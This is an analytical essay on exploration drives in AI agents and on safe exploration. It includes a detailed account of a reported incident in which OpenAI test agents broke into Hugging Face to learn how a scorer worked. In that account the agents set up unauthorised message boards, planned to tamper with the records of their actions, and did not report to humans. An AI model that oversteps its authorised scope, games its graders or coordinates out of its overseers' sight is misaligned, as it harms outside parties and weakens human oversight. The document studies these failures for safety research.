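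Returning to the furthest room reached can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose, for illustration, that one random attempt in 1,000 gets from one room to the next. An agent that starts from the first room every time needs about a billion attempts to get three rooms further, because it has to get lucky three times in a row. An agent that returns to its furthest room needs about 3,000.

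The first version of Go-Explore returned to earlier places by reloading a saved game, which nobody can do in a laboratory or on a live computer network. The team later trained an agent to make its own way back, which is slower but doesn't need a saved game. Go-Explore still has a preference for the new, but it is in the rule for choosing a starting point rather than in the agent's reward. The rule favours places in the archive that have seldom been visited.

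### Learning to explore from ordinary reward

Gwern's suggestion that reward alone can teach a system to explore has some experimental support. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained an agent only to collect reward, with no bonus. They proposed that it would still learn to explore under three conditions:

- **Repetition:** the same task comes back often enough for early discoveries to be useful later.
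- **Memory:** the agent can use what happened in earlier rounds.
- **A long view:** training gives an action credit for rewards that come in later rounds.

Their simplest task had three options, each of which gave a reward with a different, unknown probability. After each round there was a fixed chance that all three probabilities would change. The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2, which they trained further to estimate the value of each option from a record of past rounds. On their scale, choosing at random scores 0 and always knowing the best option scores 1. When the probabilities lasted 30 rounds on average, the agent scored 0.70. Posterior sampling, the method Gwern described for his robots, scored 0.61, and the epsilon-greedy rule scored 0.50.

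The agent's score fell to 0.33 when the probabilities lasted three rounds on average, and to 0.04 when they lasted one. When Rentschler and Roberts cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units in which a language model reads its input) to 32, it did no better than random choice. They conclude that exploring disappears without repetition or memory. The results fit this explanation but don't quite prove it, because the experiments mostly measured exploring by the reward it led to. An agent that has no time to use a discovery, or can't remember it, will score badly however much it explores.

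Rentschler and Roberts were surprised to find that the third condition wasn't necessary. Even when they trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, it kept exploring among the three options and scored about as well. It can't have been exploring for the sake of later rewards, since training gave it no credit for those. They suggest that the network's estimates vary irregularly with the contents of its memory, so that when it has little evidence, different options look best at different times. This resembles posterior sampling, but nobody designed it, and they admit they have no theory to support their explanation. In a harder task, crossing a grid of ice with holes in it, the agent did better when training also credited later rewards, scoring 0.67 rather than 0.41.

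But the agent learned from records of play in which a program had chosen every action at random, and Rentschler and Roberts filled its memory with more random play before each test. Random play tries everything within a few rounds when there are only three options, but it would take millions of steps to get out of the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. So the experiment shows that an agent can learn when to explore without a bonus, as long as something else has already collected examples in which exploring led to reward.

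Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe a related difficulty in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. An agent can't tell that information is useful until it knows how to use it, and it can't learn how without first getting some information. Suppose an agent loses 2 points for reading a sign and gains 10 if it then uses the information correctly. A beginner that succeeds one time in ten gains 1 point on average, for a net loss of 1, so training discourages reading signs. An agent that succeeded three times in ten would come out 1 point ahead, but the beginner may stop reading signs before it gets that good.

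*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports this failure in leading methods that train agents across many tasks on total reward alone. When exploring means giving up reward early on, the agents never learn to explore. Both teams did better by training exploration separately. Liu and colleagues gave it its own objective, which rewards the agent only for finding information relevant to the task, so the agent would have no reason to watch the random television.

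Reward can also produce a curiosity bonus. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program with two loops. The inner loop trains agents with a given bonus, and the outer loop searches for better bonuses. The bonuses it found worked in very different kinds of tasks. This resembles the idea that evolution gave people curiosity because curiosity led their ancestors to useful things. It also means that "reward is enough" can be true of the outer loop while "agents need a curiosity bonus" is true of the agents in the inner loop.

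### Language models

Unlike the Atari agents, a language model trained on human text already makes sensible attempts at many problems. Developers commonly have it write several answers to a problem, then check which are right and train the model to be more likely to repeat the steps in those answers. The model explores because it picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary.

This training tends to reduce the variety of attempts that it relies on for exploration. In an example with invented numbers, a model uses method A on 90 per cent of attempts and method B on 10 per cent. A solves most training problems, so training raises its share to 99.9 per cent. The model becomes more reliable on those problems, but on a problem that only B can solve, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts falls from 99.5 per cent to about 5 per cent.

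Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 in models trained on subjects such as mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with many attempts. The difference matters more for discovery than for office work, because a researcher needs only one of her attempts to succeed.

A diversity bonus could counteract the narrowing. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point plus a bonus equal to half the fraction of other answers that used a different method. If ten answers are all correct, with nine using method A and one using method B, each A answer earns about 1.06 points and the B answer earns 1.5. B therefore becomes more common until its advantage disappears.

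The designer has to decide whether wrong answers get the bonus too. If wrong answers get it, the bonus is the only reward available on a problem the model can't solve, so training pushes the model towards strange answers even when they are no closer to a solution. If they don't, the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to explore. The company training a tester to find faults in another AI faces much the same choice.

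Language models have also had trouble exploring while they carry out a task. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had several models choose repeatedly among options with unknown payouts. The only setup that explored satisfactorily used GPT-4, had it reason in writing, and gave it a summary of its past results. The need for a summary suggests that part of the difficulty was keeping track of what the model had tried, rather than a lack of interest in trying things.

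### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests exploration in language models more directly. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and acts using a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out both by trying things. The designers avoided words, numbers and anything that looked like an existing game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people finished.

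Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If a typical good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent, for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1 per cent. Agents therefore have to explore, but stop as soon as they know enough. A strong preference for novelty would lower the score, since every action an agent takes just to see what happens counts against it.

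When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent. A much simpler program had won a small trial competition in 2025 by scoring 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those. This is a crude built-in preference for making things happen, and for a while it seemed to help more than a large language model's general knowledge, though the two scores come from different sets of games.

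The gap didn't last. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

Better memory seems to explain much of that difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither change gave the model a new reason to explore. As with Go-Explore, scores improved because the agent kept what it had already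 found.

It is harder to say what produced Astra's skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which doesn't show whether any of that training rewarded novelty. The score of 62.7 per cent doesn't show this either, because a model could reach it through a curiosity bonus from its developers, through practice on thousands of similar games for ordinary reward, or by reasoning well enough to design its own experiments.

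The foundation keeps most of the games private so that a model can't memorise them, but a developer could still generate many lookalikes to train on. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the puzzles' own numbering without being told which number stood for which colour. If Astra had similar practice, its score would show that repetition can teach exploring, as Rentschler and Roberts argue, but would be weaker evidence of how it would explore somewhere unfamiliar.

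Outsiders can't turn off parts of Astra to see how it performs without them, but they can do this with open entries, because teams must publish their methods to receive the foundation's prize money. In the competition's first round of prizes in 2026, ARC Prize reported that one of the three winning entries had done best with all its extra components turned off.

ARC Prize says that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so it can't have spent many on idle curiosity. This is only a hint about its drives, because it had instructions to win, and a person who loves exploring can also hurry when someone is keeping score. Newer models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports as first on a general index of AI ability. That index combines many kinds of test, so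 a high rank is weak evidence of how a model explores.

### When a bonus is worth adding

Before adding a bonus, a designer could ask how the agent would find its first reward without one. If that would take extraordinary luck, as in the *Doom* maze, a bonus can make learning possible. The bonus works best when new things tend to lie on the way to the goal and when it fades as the agent learns.

An exploration bonus may add nothing if the system already succeeds sometimes, as in *Gravitar*. A language model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has enough successes to learn from, and a few examples from human players can replace millions of random steps. A bonus is more likely to help when training has narrowed the model's answers, or when nobody has solved the problem and no examples exist.

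Learning systems need a source of variety, but it doesn't have to be a reward for novelty. Chance, saved positions and records of other people's exploration have all worked. Byrnes also suggests that a system may need a novelty reward only while it learns.

A novelty bonus misdirects an agent when what is new isn't useful. The television only wastes the agent's time. The skulls and laser gates are more worrying, because they suggest that a bonus for rare situations can draw an agent towards dangerous ones. Like the formula for the value of information, these bonuses don't account for whether the agent has permission to explore.

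## Do AI systems overstep limits without being given a drive to do so?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises to do on its own computers and had not asked them to attack another company. There is no public sign that OpenAI had given them an exploratory drive. If agents can go this far beyond their authorised scope without one, leaving the drive out won't be enough to keep an AI within its limits.

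### Four explanations

Suppose again that an owner asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent finds a folder of staff emails it isn't authorised to open. The agent might open the folder for several reasons, even if nobody designed it to be curious.

One possible explanation is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people exploring where they were told not to go. Developers then often train the model to behave like a particular character, and they may want that character to be curious. The agent might open the folder because a character like that would. If so, it should sometimes open the folder even when the emails can't help with the repair. We would expect the same from an agent with an exploratory drive, and imitation might give an agent such a drive without anyone intending it.

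Reinforcement could have the same effect without any human example. If an agent scored well in training whenever it got around an obstacle, it would learn to get around obstacles. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way the designer did not intend. If this explanation is right, agents should overstep where a shortcut raises the score or resembles shortcuts that raised it before. The agent would open the folder if the emails might reveal how the owner planned to test the repair.

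The agent could also work out on the spot, by instrumental reasoning, that the emails are worth reading. In that case, it should stop trying to read them once the information is useless. If the owner told it exactly how the test worked, an agent reasoning this way would leave the folder shut, while one acting from a trained habit might open it anyway.

Finally, the agent may not know that the emails are off limits. Owners rarely list everything an agent must leave alone, and a test environment can be set up wrongly. If the agent oversteps because it doesn't know the limit, it should stop when the owner states the limit clearly.

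Several of these could be true of the same agent. For example, an agent might learn from reward to reason about shortcuts, and then reason its way past a limit its owner had stated badly.

### Human-like or alien motives

Imitation is a better explanation if training gives AI systems fairly human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that training leaves a system with a mix of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour. They say the same drives could lead to catastrophe once the system becomes more powerful or meets situations unlike those in training. If they are right, human curiosity is a poor guide to why an AI oversteps its limits.

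The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in an essay on the book, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He points out that evolution could not give early humans a motive to pursue genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so its motives are more likely to involve them. He also considers it significant that quite basic training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations. He argues that people who count each case of bad behaviour as evidence that AI motives are alien should count the good cases as evidence too.

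Carlsmith adds that when AI systems have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. This is some evidence for his side, but it doesn't separate the two views very well. A strange drive to score highly would also look like a wish to finish the task, at least until the system could score higher by doing something its owner didn't want. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that current systems would turn out to be quite alien if we really understood them.

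Carlsmith's main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that safety depends less on an AI having humanlike reasons than they think. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes some mistakes no human would. Likewise, an AI that refuses to go beyond its instructions could be safe even if its reasons were odd, as long as the refusal holds up in whatever dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from machines cleverer than people.

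### Measuring curiosity as a risk

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to directly measure five motives that could help an AI escape human control: curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). They define curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, so their definition already includes overstepping.

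They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model's curiosity score, from 0 to 1, is the average of its results on two tests:

- **Ambiguous requests.** The model receives 200 unclear requests, and its result is the share to which it replies with a clarifying question.
- **Costly exploration.** The model answers 150 multiple-choice questions that set exploring something unknown against a cost to safety. Its result is the share in which it chooses to explore.

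Curiosity generally scored lower than the other motives. Many models scored around 0.5 or higher for sycophancy and for favouring AI. Curiosity did not exceed 0.3 in Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model that Huang and colleagues later retrained.

The scoring of ambiguous requests seems backwards, because asking makes a model less likely to overstep by accident, as with the photos on the shared drive. A model that responds to 60 per cent of the ambiguous requests with a question and never chooses costly exploration gets a curiosity score of 0.30. A model that never asks and chooses costly exploration 40 per cent of the time scores only 0.20. The measure therefore ranks the careful model as more dangerous, and a developer who trained a model to lower its score might teach it to stop asking.

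Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.84, which is easy to mistake for a finding about curiosity. It concerns a combined score:

combined score = motive × capability × evasion

Motive is the average of the five motive scores, capability covers skills such as hacking, and evasion covers getting past a monitor, which is another AI. The researchers compared this combined score with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. A model failed if it did something the researchers had defined as dangerous and the monitor didn't catch it. The combined score could predict these failures well even if the curiosity score predicted nothing, because curiosity is only one-fifth of one of the three factors.

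The clarifying questions also affect the combined score. A model that asks them in 60 per cent of cases instead of never gains 0.3 on its curiosity score and therefore 0.06 on its motive score. For a model with a capability score of 0.6 and an evasion score of 0.4, this raises the combined score by about 0.014, which is noticeable because the scores Huang and colleagues report range only from 0.06 to 0.17.

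Thirteen models is also a small sample, and five of them are closely related Qwen models. Even if the 13 had been chosen at random, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95.

Some of the simulated cases provide little evidence about motives. In one that is supposed to involve curiosity, an agent must analyse malicious software and then destroy it, and it fails if it secretly keeps a copy. But in the example Huang and colleagues print, the agent's standing instructions told it to keep a hidden copy, so an agent that does so may be following a bad instruction rather than its own curiosity.

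In their retraining experiment, training Qwen3.5-27B against all five motives cut its average failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent. Leaving out curiosity and power-seeking cut the rate by the same amount and did less harm to the model's general abilities. This is only weak evidence that curiosity mattered little to those failures, because the model had little measured curiosity to remove and the five-motive version spent less training on each motive.

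### Agents with nothing to do

A more natural way to look for an exploratory drive is to give an agent no task and see what it does. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). He gave agents a lasting memory and a loop that fed their own output back to them, then ran six leading models a total of 18 times. Some agents started projects and kept working on them. Others ran experiments on their own thinking or wrote at length about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern on every run.

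So agents can stay busy without an outside task, and some of what they do looks like curiosity. This behavior fits imitation better than score-seeking, because the agents had no score to pursue. It doesn't show that they have a drive, though, since training rewards models for producing work that looks useful, and an agent in a loop has to produce something. The differences between models also suggest that habits from each developer's training matter at least as much as anything common to all language models.

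The study wasn't designed to test whether agents overstep limits. To test that, a researcher would have to give an idle agent access to something it had been told to leave alone, and make sure the agent had nothing to gain by touching it.

### What the agents were doing at Hugging Face

The July break-in is a better test of whether agents respect limits, although nobody planned it as one. OpenAI describes the exercises as routine tests of the hacking abilities of a research model used only internally. The exercises came from ExploitGym, a public set of tasks in which an agent must retrieve a piece of data from a target program. The instructions limited the agent to one specified flaw and stated that using any other approach would count as failure.

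ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into through the flaw the agents were told to use. These targets were included by accident, because it is hard to judge whether such flaws can be exploited.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of the internal model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

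OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the data each task asked for, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. So they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face to try to find out how the scorer worked.

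The agents got into another company's private databases to learn how to get past a check that OpenAI had not set up.

### Curiosity or pursuit of the score

People first took the attack for ordinary cheating. On 22 July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the model had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This sounds more like curiosity, but an agent that tries to find out how it is scored probably wants a better score too.

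The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were after marks. An AI program sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
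| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since 97 of the 100 mentioned the scorer, at least 41 of the 44 that were exploring opportunistically must also have been interested in it. The program classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the sorting in detail. They warn that the program, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved, made mistakes and tended to adopt the outlook of the agents it was reading about. But the sorting would have to be badly wrong for curiosity to have been the main motive.

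Some agents weighed the value of information against the risk of getting it, much as a calculating agent would. One had prepared an experiment that would have shown the others how the scorer worked. Shortly before handing in its task, it estimated that it was already more than 90 per cent sure of what it needed to know and that the experiment carried perhaps a 20 per cent risk of spoiling its result, so it cancelled the experiment. An agent that valued discovery for its own sake might have gone ahead.

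Another agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the target programs. They found none, and the coordinating agent seems to have dropped the attack. This is what we would expect if it was reasoning instrumentally, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

Other behaviour fits this explanation less well. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. One decided to do a piece of work partly for its "intellectual value". Many shared what they found even though doing so didn't help with their own task. Some went further and ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, which few students would do to help strangers cheat on an exam.

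The volunteers may have had reasons other than an exploratory drive for making these sacrifices, even though they resemble the sign of one described earlier, in which an agent gives up reward in its last round to try something new. Agents organising the experiments often looked for volunteers with little time left, but hundreds of other agents had many rounds to go and could use the results. An agent that cared about their success could have calculated that the experiment was worthwhile. Several volunteers also believed that they had already spoiled their own chances and had nothing to lose.

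The agents may have cared about the others because of their training. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain situations, and they may have carried this habit into a situation where nobody wanted it. Imitation could also have contributed, since the agents greeted each other with excitement, apologised for false alarms and took on roles such as owner and recruiter. But a language model would probably describe almost any motive in human terms, so the tone of its reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted.

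### Signs of reinforcement

Many of the agents wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read. They showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record would have seen that too. They also rarely considered how to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the agents had learned to manage mainly what affected their score.

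Agents had already been using unauthorised message boards during training since at least May. On 6 July OpenAI wiped one that agents had used in June, and by 8 July a new set of agents had built another. Training may have strengthened the habit, or similar agents facing the same obstacles may have found the same solution again.

Outsiders can't yet tell whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigators to examine this question, but it was outside the scope of the July investigation. OpenAI also removed details of the internal model's training from the published report to protect its intellectual property. The model may therefore have been rewarded for exploring without anyone outside the company knowing. Wijk and colleagues understand only that OpenAI did not build the model to demonstrate dangerous tendencies.

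### Whether the agents knew the limits

Unclear limits can't explain much of the July attack. Wijk and colleagues found many agents that recognised they were doing something unintended, and none that decided the attack was part of the task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then gave two reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it."

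Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off soon joined in. They had usually come to the board looking for a way to cheat, so this figure doesn't apply to agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, about 6 per cent used the board, though some of the others may have cheated in other ways.

A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another used stolen credentials but decided not to shut down or delete any of Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request some data, and dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. No agent reported the attack to a human, and only a handful considered doing so.

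In Carlsmith's terms, the agents' inhibition was too weak. They could tell which actions were forbidden, but this rarely changed what they did. Stating the limits more clearly might still help a little, because the instructions mainly covered how to attack the target and seem to have left many agents to infer that other companies were off limits. Some agents also came to treat the message board as an authority. One found credentials, noticed that the board had not prohibited their use, and concluded that it was free to try them.

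### Misconfigured tests and missing safeguards

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic had configured its tests wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

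Unclear limits are a more plausible explanation there. If a developer tells an agent to attack practice targets and accidentally leaves a real company within reach, the agent may break in while believing that it is following instructions. Correct configuration would solve most of that problem, but not if the agent realised that the target was real and carried on. The important evidence is therefore what each agent believed at the time.

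Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and point to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests. OpenAI's training can't be the whole explanation if agents trained elsewhere do the same thing. But large developers all train on human text and reward agents for success, so this evidence doesn't help determine whether the behaviour comes from imitation or reinforcement.

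Missing safeguards help to explain why the attack succeeded, but not why the agents attempted it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models were operating under reduced safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had turned off the separate programs that normally block hacking because they would have interfered with a test of hacking ability. Wijk and colleagues think those programs would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

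A developer could separate the explanations by rerunning the exercises in a sealed environment and changing one thing at a time. If agents stopped looking for ways around the rules when every task was possible, that would point to pursuit of the score. If they were told truthfully how the scorer worked, they would have no need to investigate it, so any that still tried to break in would be acting from habit or from something like curiosity. An explicit ban on touching outside systems would test how much of the problem came from unclear limits. OpenAI can't easily run these tests on the model most responsible for the attack, which it says it has deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access (OpenAI, 2026). It could run them on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same attack and is available to the public.

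## What it costs to keep exploration within limits

An agent often finds out that an action is dangerous only by taking it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces this dilemma to a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them, so it can only guess.

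A designer who wants an agent to explore safely therefore has to supply something that reasoning can't, such as knowledge of what is safe, a place where mistakes don't matter, or someone to ask. Each of these lowers reward, slows learning or takes people's time.

### Caps, simulations, safe regions and penalties

One method caps expected harm while the agent pursues reward. If r is the reward at each step, c is the harm, T is the number of steps and d is the most harm the designer will accept, the agent should

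maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] while keeping E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes (the numbers are invented). The short route earns 10 points a trip and averages 0.04 collisions, while the long route earns 6 points and has no collisions. If the robot is capped at an average of 0.01 collisions a trip, it can take the short route a quarter of the time. It then averages 7 points a trip, 3 fewer than it would without the cap. Engineers often enforce a cap by subtracting a penalty from the robot's score for each collision, raising the penalty while the robot exceeds the cap and lowering it while the robot is below the cap. Here the penalty would settle at 100 points a collision, which brings the short route's average down to 6 points, the same as the long route's.

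The robot still has to learn that the short route is dangerous. If it learns from its own trips, a hundred of them will cause about four collisions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two methods that provably keep an agent within safety limits it doesn't initially know. Both assume that the agent already knows one safe way to behave, can observe how much harm it does, and is reset by somebody from time to time. A robot that knows the long route might meet these conditions, but one that has just arrived in an unfamiliar city wouldn't.

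The robot could have its collisions in a simulation instead, where they use only computing time. Problems arise later if the real streets differ from the simulated ones. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain that even measuring this difference is laborious, because researchers need a physical robot, a simulation of it, and a physical copy of the simulated surroundings. A system like POET adds to the work because it keeps inventing obstacle courses, and somebody would have to build each one by hand. As an easier substitute, they suggest training agents in a crude simulation and testing them in a more accurate one.

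Simulation also has limits that better physics won't remove. Plaut and his co-authors expect any sufficiently general agent to meet real-world situations that no laboratory prepared it for. And a practice environment protects outsiders only if the agent stays in it, but OpenAI's agents left theirs in July.

Another approach lets the agent explore only close to what it already knows to be safe. A chemist might know that 6 grams of an additive is safe, with a safety margin of 10 units, and that each extra gram reduces the margin by at most 5. She can safely try anything up to 8 grams. If she tries 7.5 and measures a margin of 8, she can go up to 9.1. The range she knows to be safe grows slowly with each measurement, and it can't extend past an unsafe amount. If amounts between 10 and 12 grams explode while 14 grams is both safe and best, she will never discover that, even though she could mix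 14 grams without mixing 11.

This makes the method's losses hard to measure outside a simulation, because they depend on how good the options beyond the gap are, and a cautious agent never finds that out. Lehman and Stanley had a similar problem with their maze, where the way to the exit led through places that looked unpromising.

A designer can also penalise side effects. The agent then maximises

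reward − β × impact

where impact measures how much the agent changes the world beyond its task, for instance by counting the situations it makes unreachable. Once a robot vacuum has broken a vase, nothing it does will bring back the room with the vase intact. Suppose that driving straight through earns the vacuum 10 points but breaks the vase, with an impact of 1, and that going round earns 8. Any β above 2 saves the vase, at a cost of 2 points.

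Useful work has side effects too, so an impact penalty can discourage it. If β is 3, and a repair worth 10 points requires drilling through a wall, with an impact of 5, the penalty is 15 and the agent will leave the repair undone. A penalty large enough to prevent every disaster might also prevent discoveries that change a great deal. Hughes and colleagues hope that impact penalties and safe exploration can carry over to open-ended systems, but they report no tests.

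### Asking before acting

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to learn about danger by experience. In the model used by Plaut and colleagues in 2024, the agent faces a new situation at every step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each step has some probability μ of passing without catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is

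μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never sees these probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's answers, since in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

The central assumption is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

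for some fixed number L. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also good for a 3.1 mm spot.

That assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another.

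Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks only 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections go without an answer, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them. In the proof, each wrong action's risk is low enough to satisfy the assumption, averaging 1 in 40,000 here. But the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

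So they add an assumption that the mentor's way of choosing is learnable. The agent knows a family of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the family has to be simple enough for an ordinary learning program to master when no catastrophe is possible. For some families, the situations also mustn't cluster too tightly. The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight, and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks some questions at random to keep these weights up to date.
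2. In each new situation, it uses the weights to pick a policy and sees what that policy would do.
3. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action.
4. If that situation is similar enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

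How fast the questions become rarer depends on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. In the 2024 paper the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and in the 2025 follow-up as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that gives these shares of steps with a question:

| Measurements (n) | 2024 method, a million steps | 2025 method, a million steps | 2025 method, a trillion steps |
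|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 87% |

These are upper limits, so an agent might ask less often. But the pattern is discouraging for complicated tasks. Even if the agent asked about only 10 per cent of its decisions, a million decisions would require 100,000 answers, and a mentor who spent a minute on each would need about 42 forty-hour weeks. The safety guarantee also weakens. With ten measurements and every constant set to 1, the 2024 limit on the extra chance of catastrophe stays above 100 per cent, and so provides no guarantee, until the agent has taken more than 10⁴¹ steps.

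An agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the follow-up by Plaut and colleagues also includes a guarantee about reward. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each act independently, and compare their rewards. This comparison is stricter than the one in Cohen's theorem about agents that try everything, which counts an agent already stuck in the bad state as doing as well as it can. Under the stricter comparison, the agent's average reward per step still approaches the mentor's.

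They say the method isn't ready for practical use. It assumes that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are, but recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major unsolved problem. The agent also starts with no knowledge except the family of policies, and they think an initial set of recorded experience could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. Cohen's Mentee handed over only about 7 per cent of its steps, but in a very small simulated world.

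Matching the mentor is a modest goal for discovery. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy showing that an agent can eventually do as well as possible if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The mentor doesn't need to know which action is best. The proof covers only a limited number of situations and theories about the world, but it suggests a sensible division of work in which people identify safe actions and the machine learns which of them are good.

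### When nobody knows what the search will produce

Capping harm requires a way to measure it, and a mentor has to understand what she is looking at. Both are harder when a system is meant to produce things nobody has thought of. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which such a search can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the program rewards. The agents' own incentives are whatever goals the resulting agents come to pursue.

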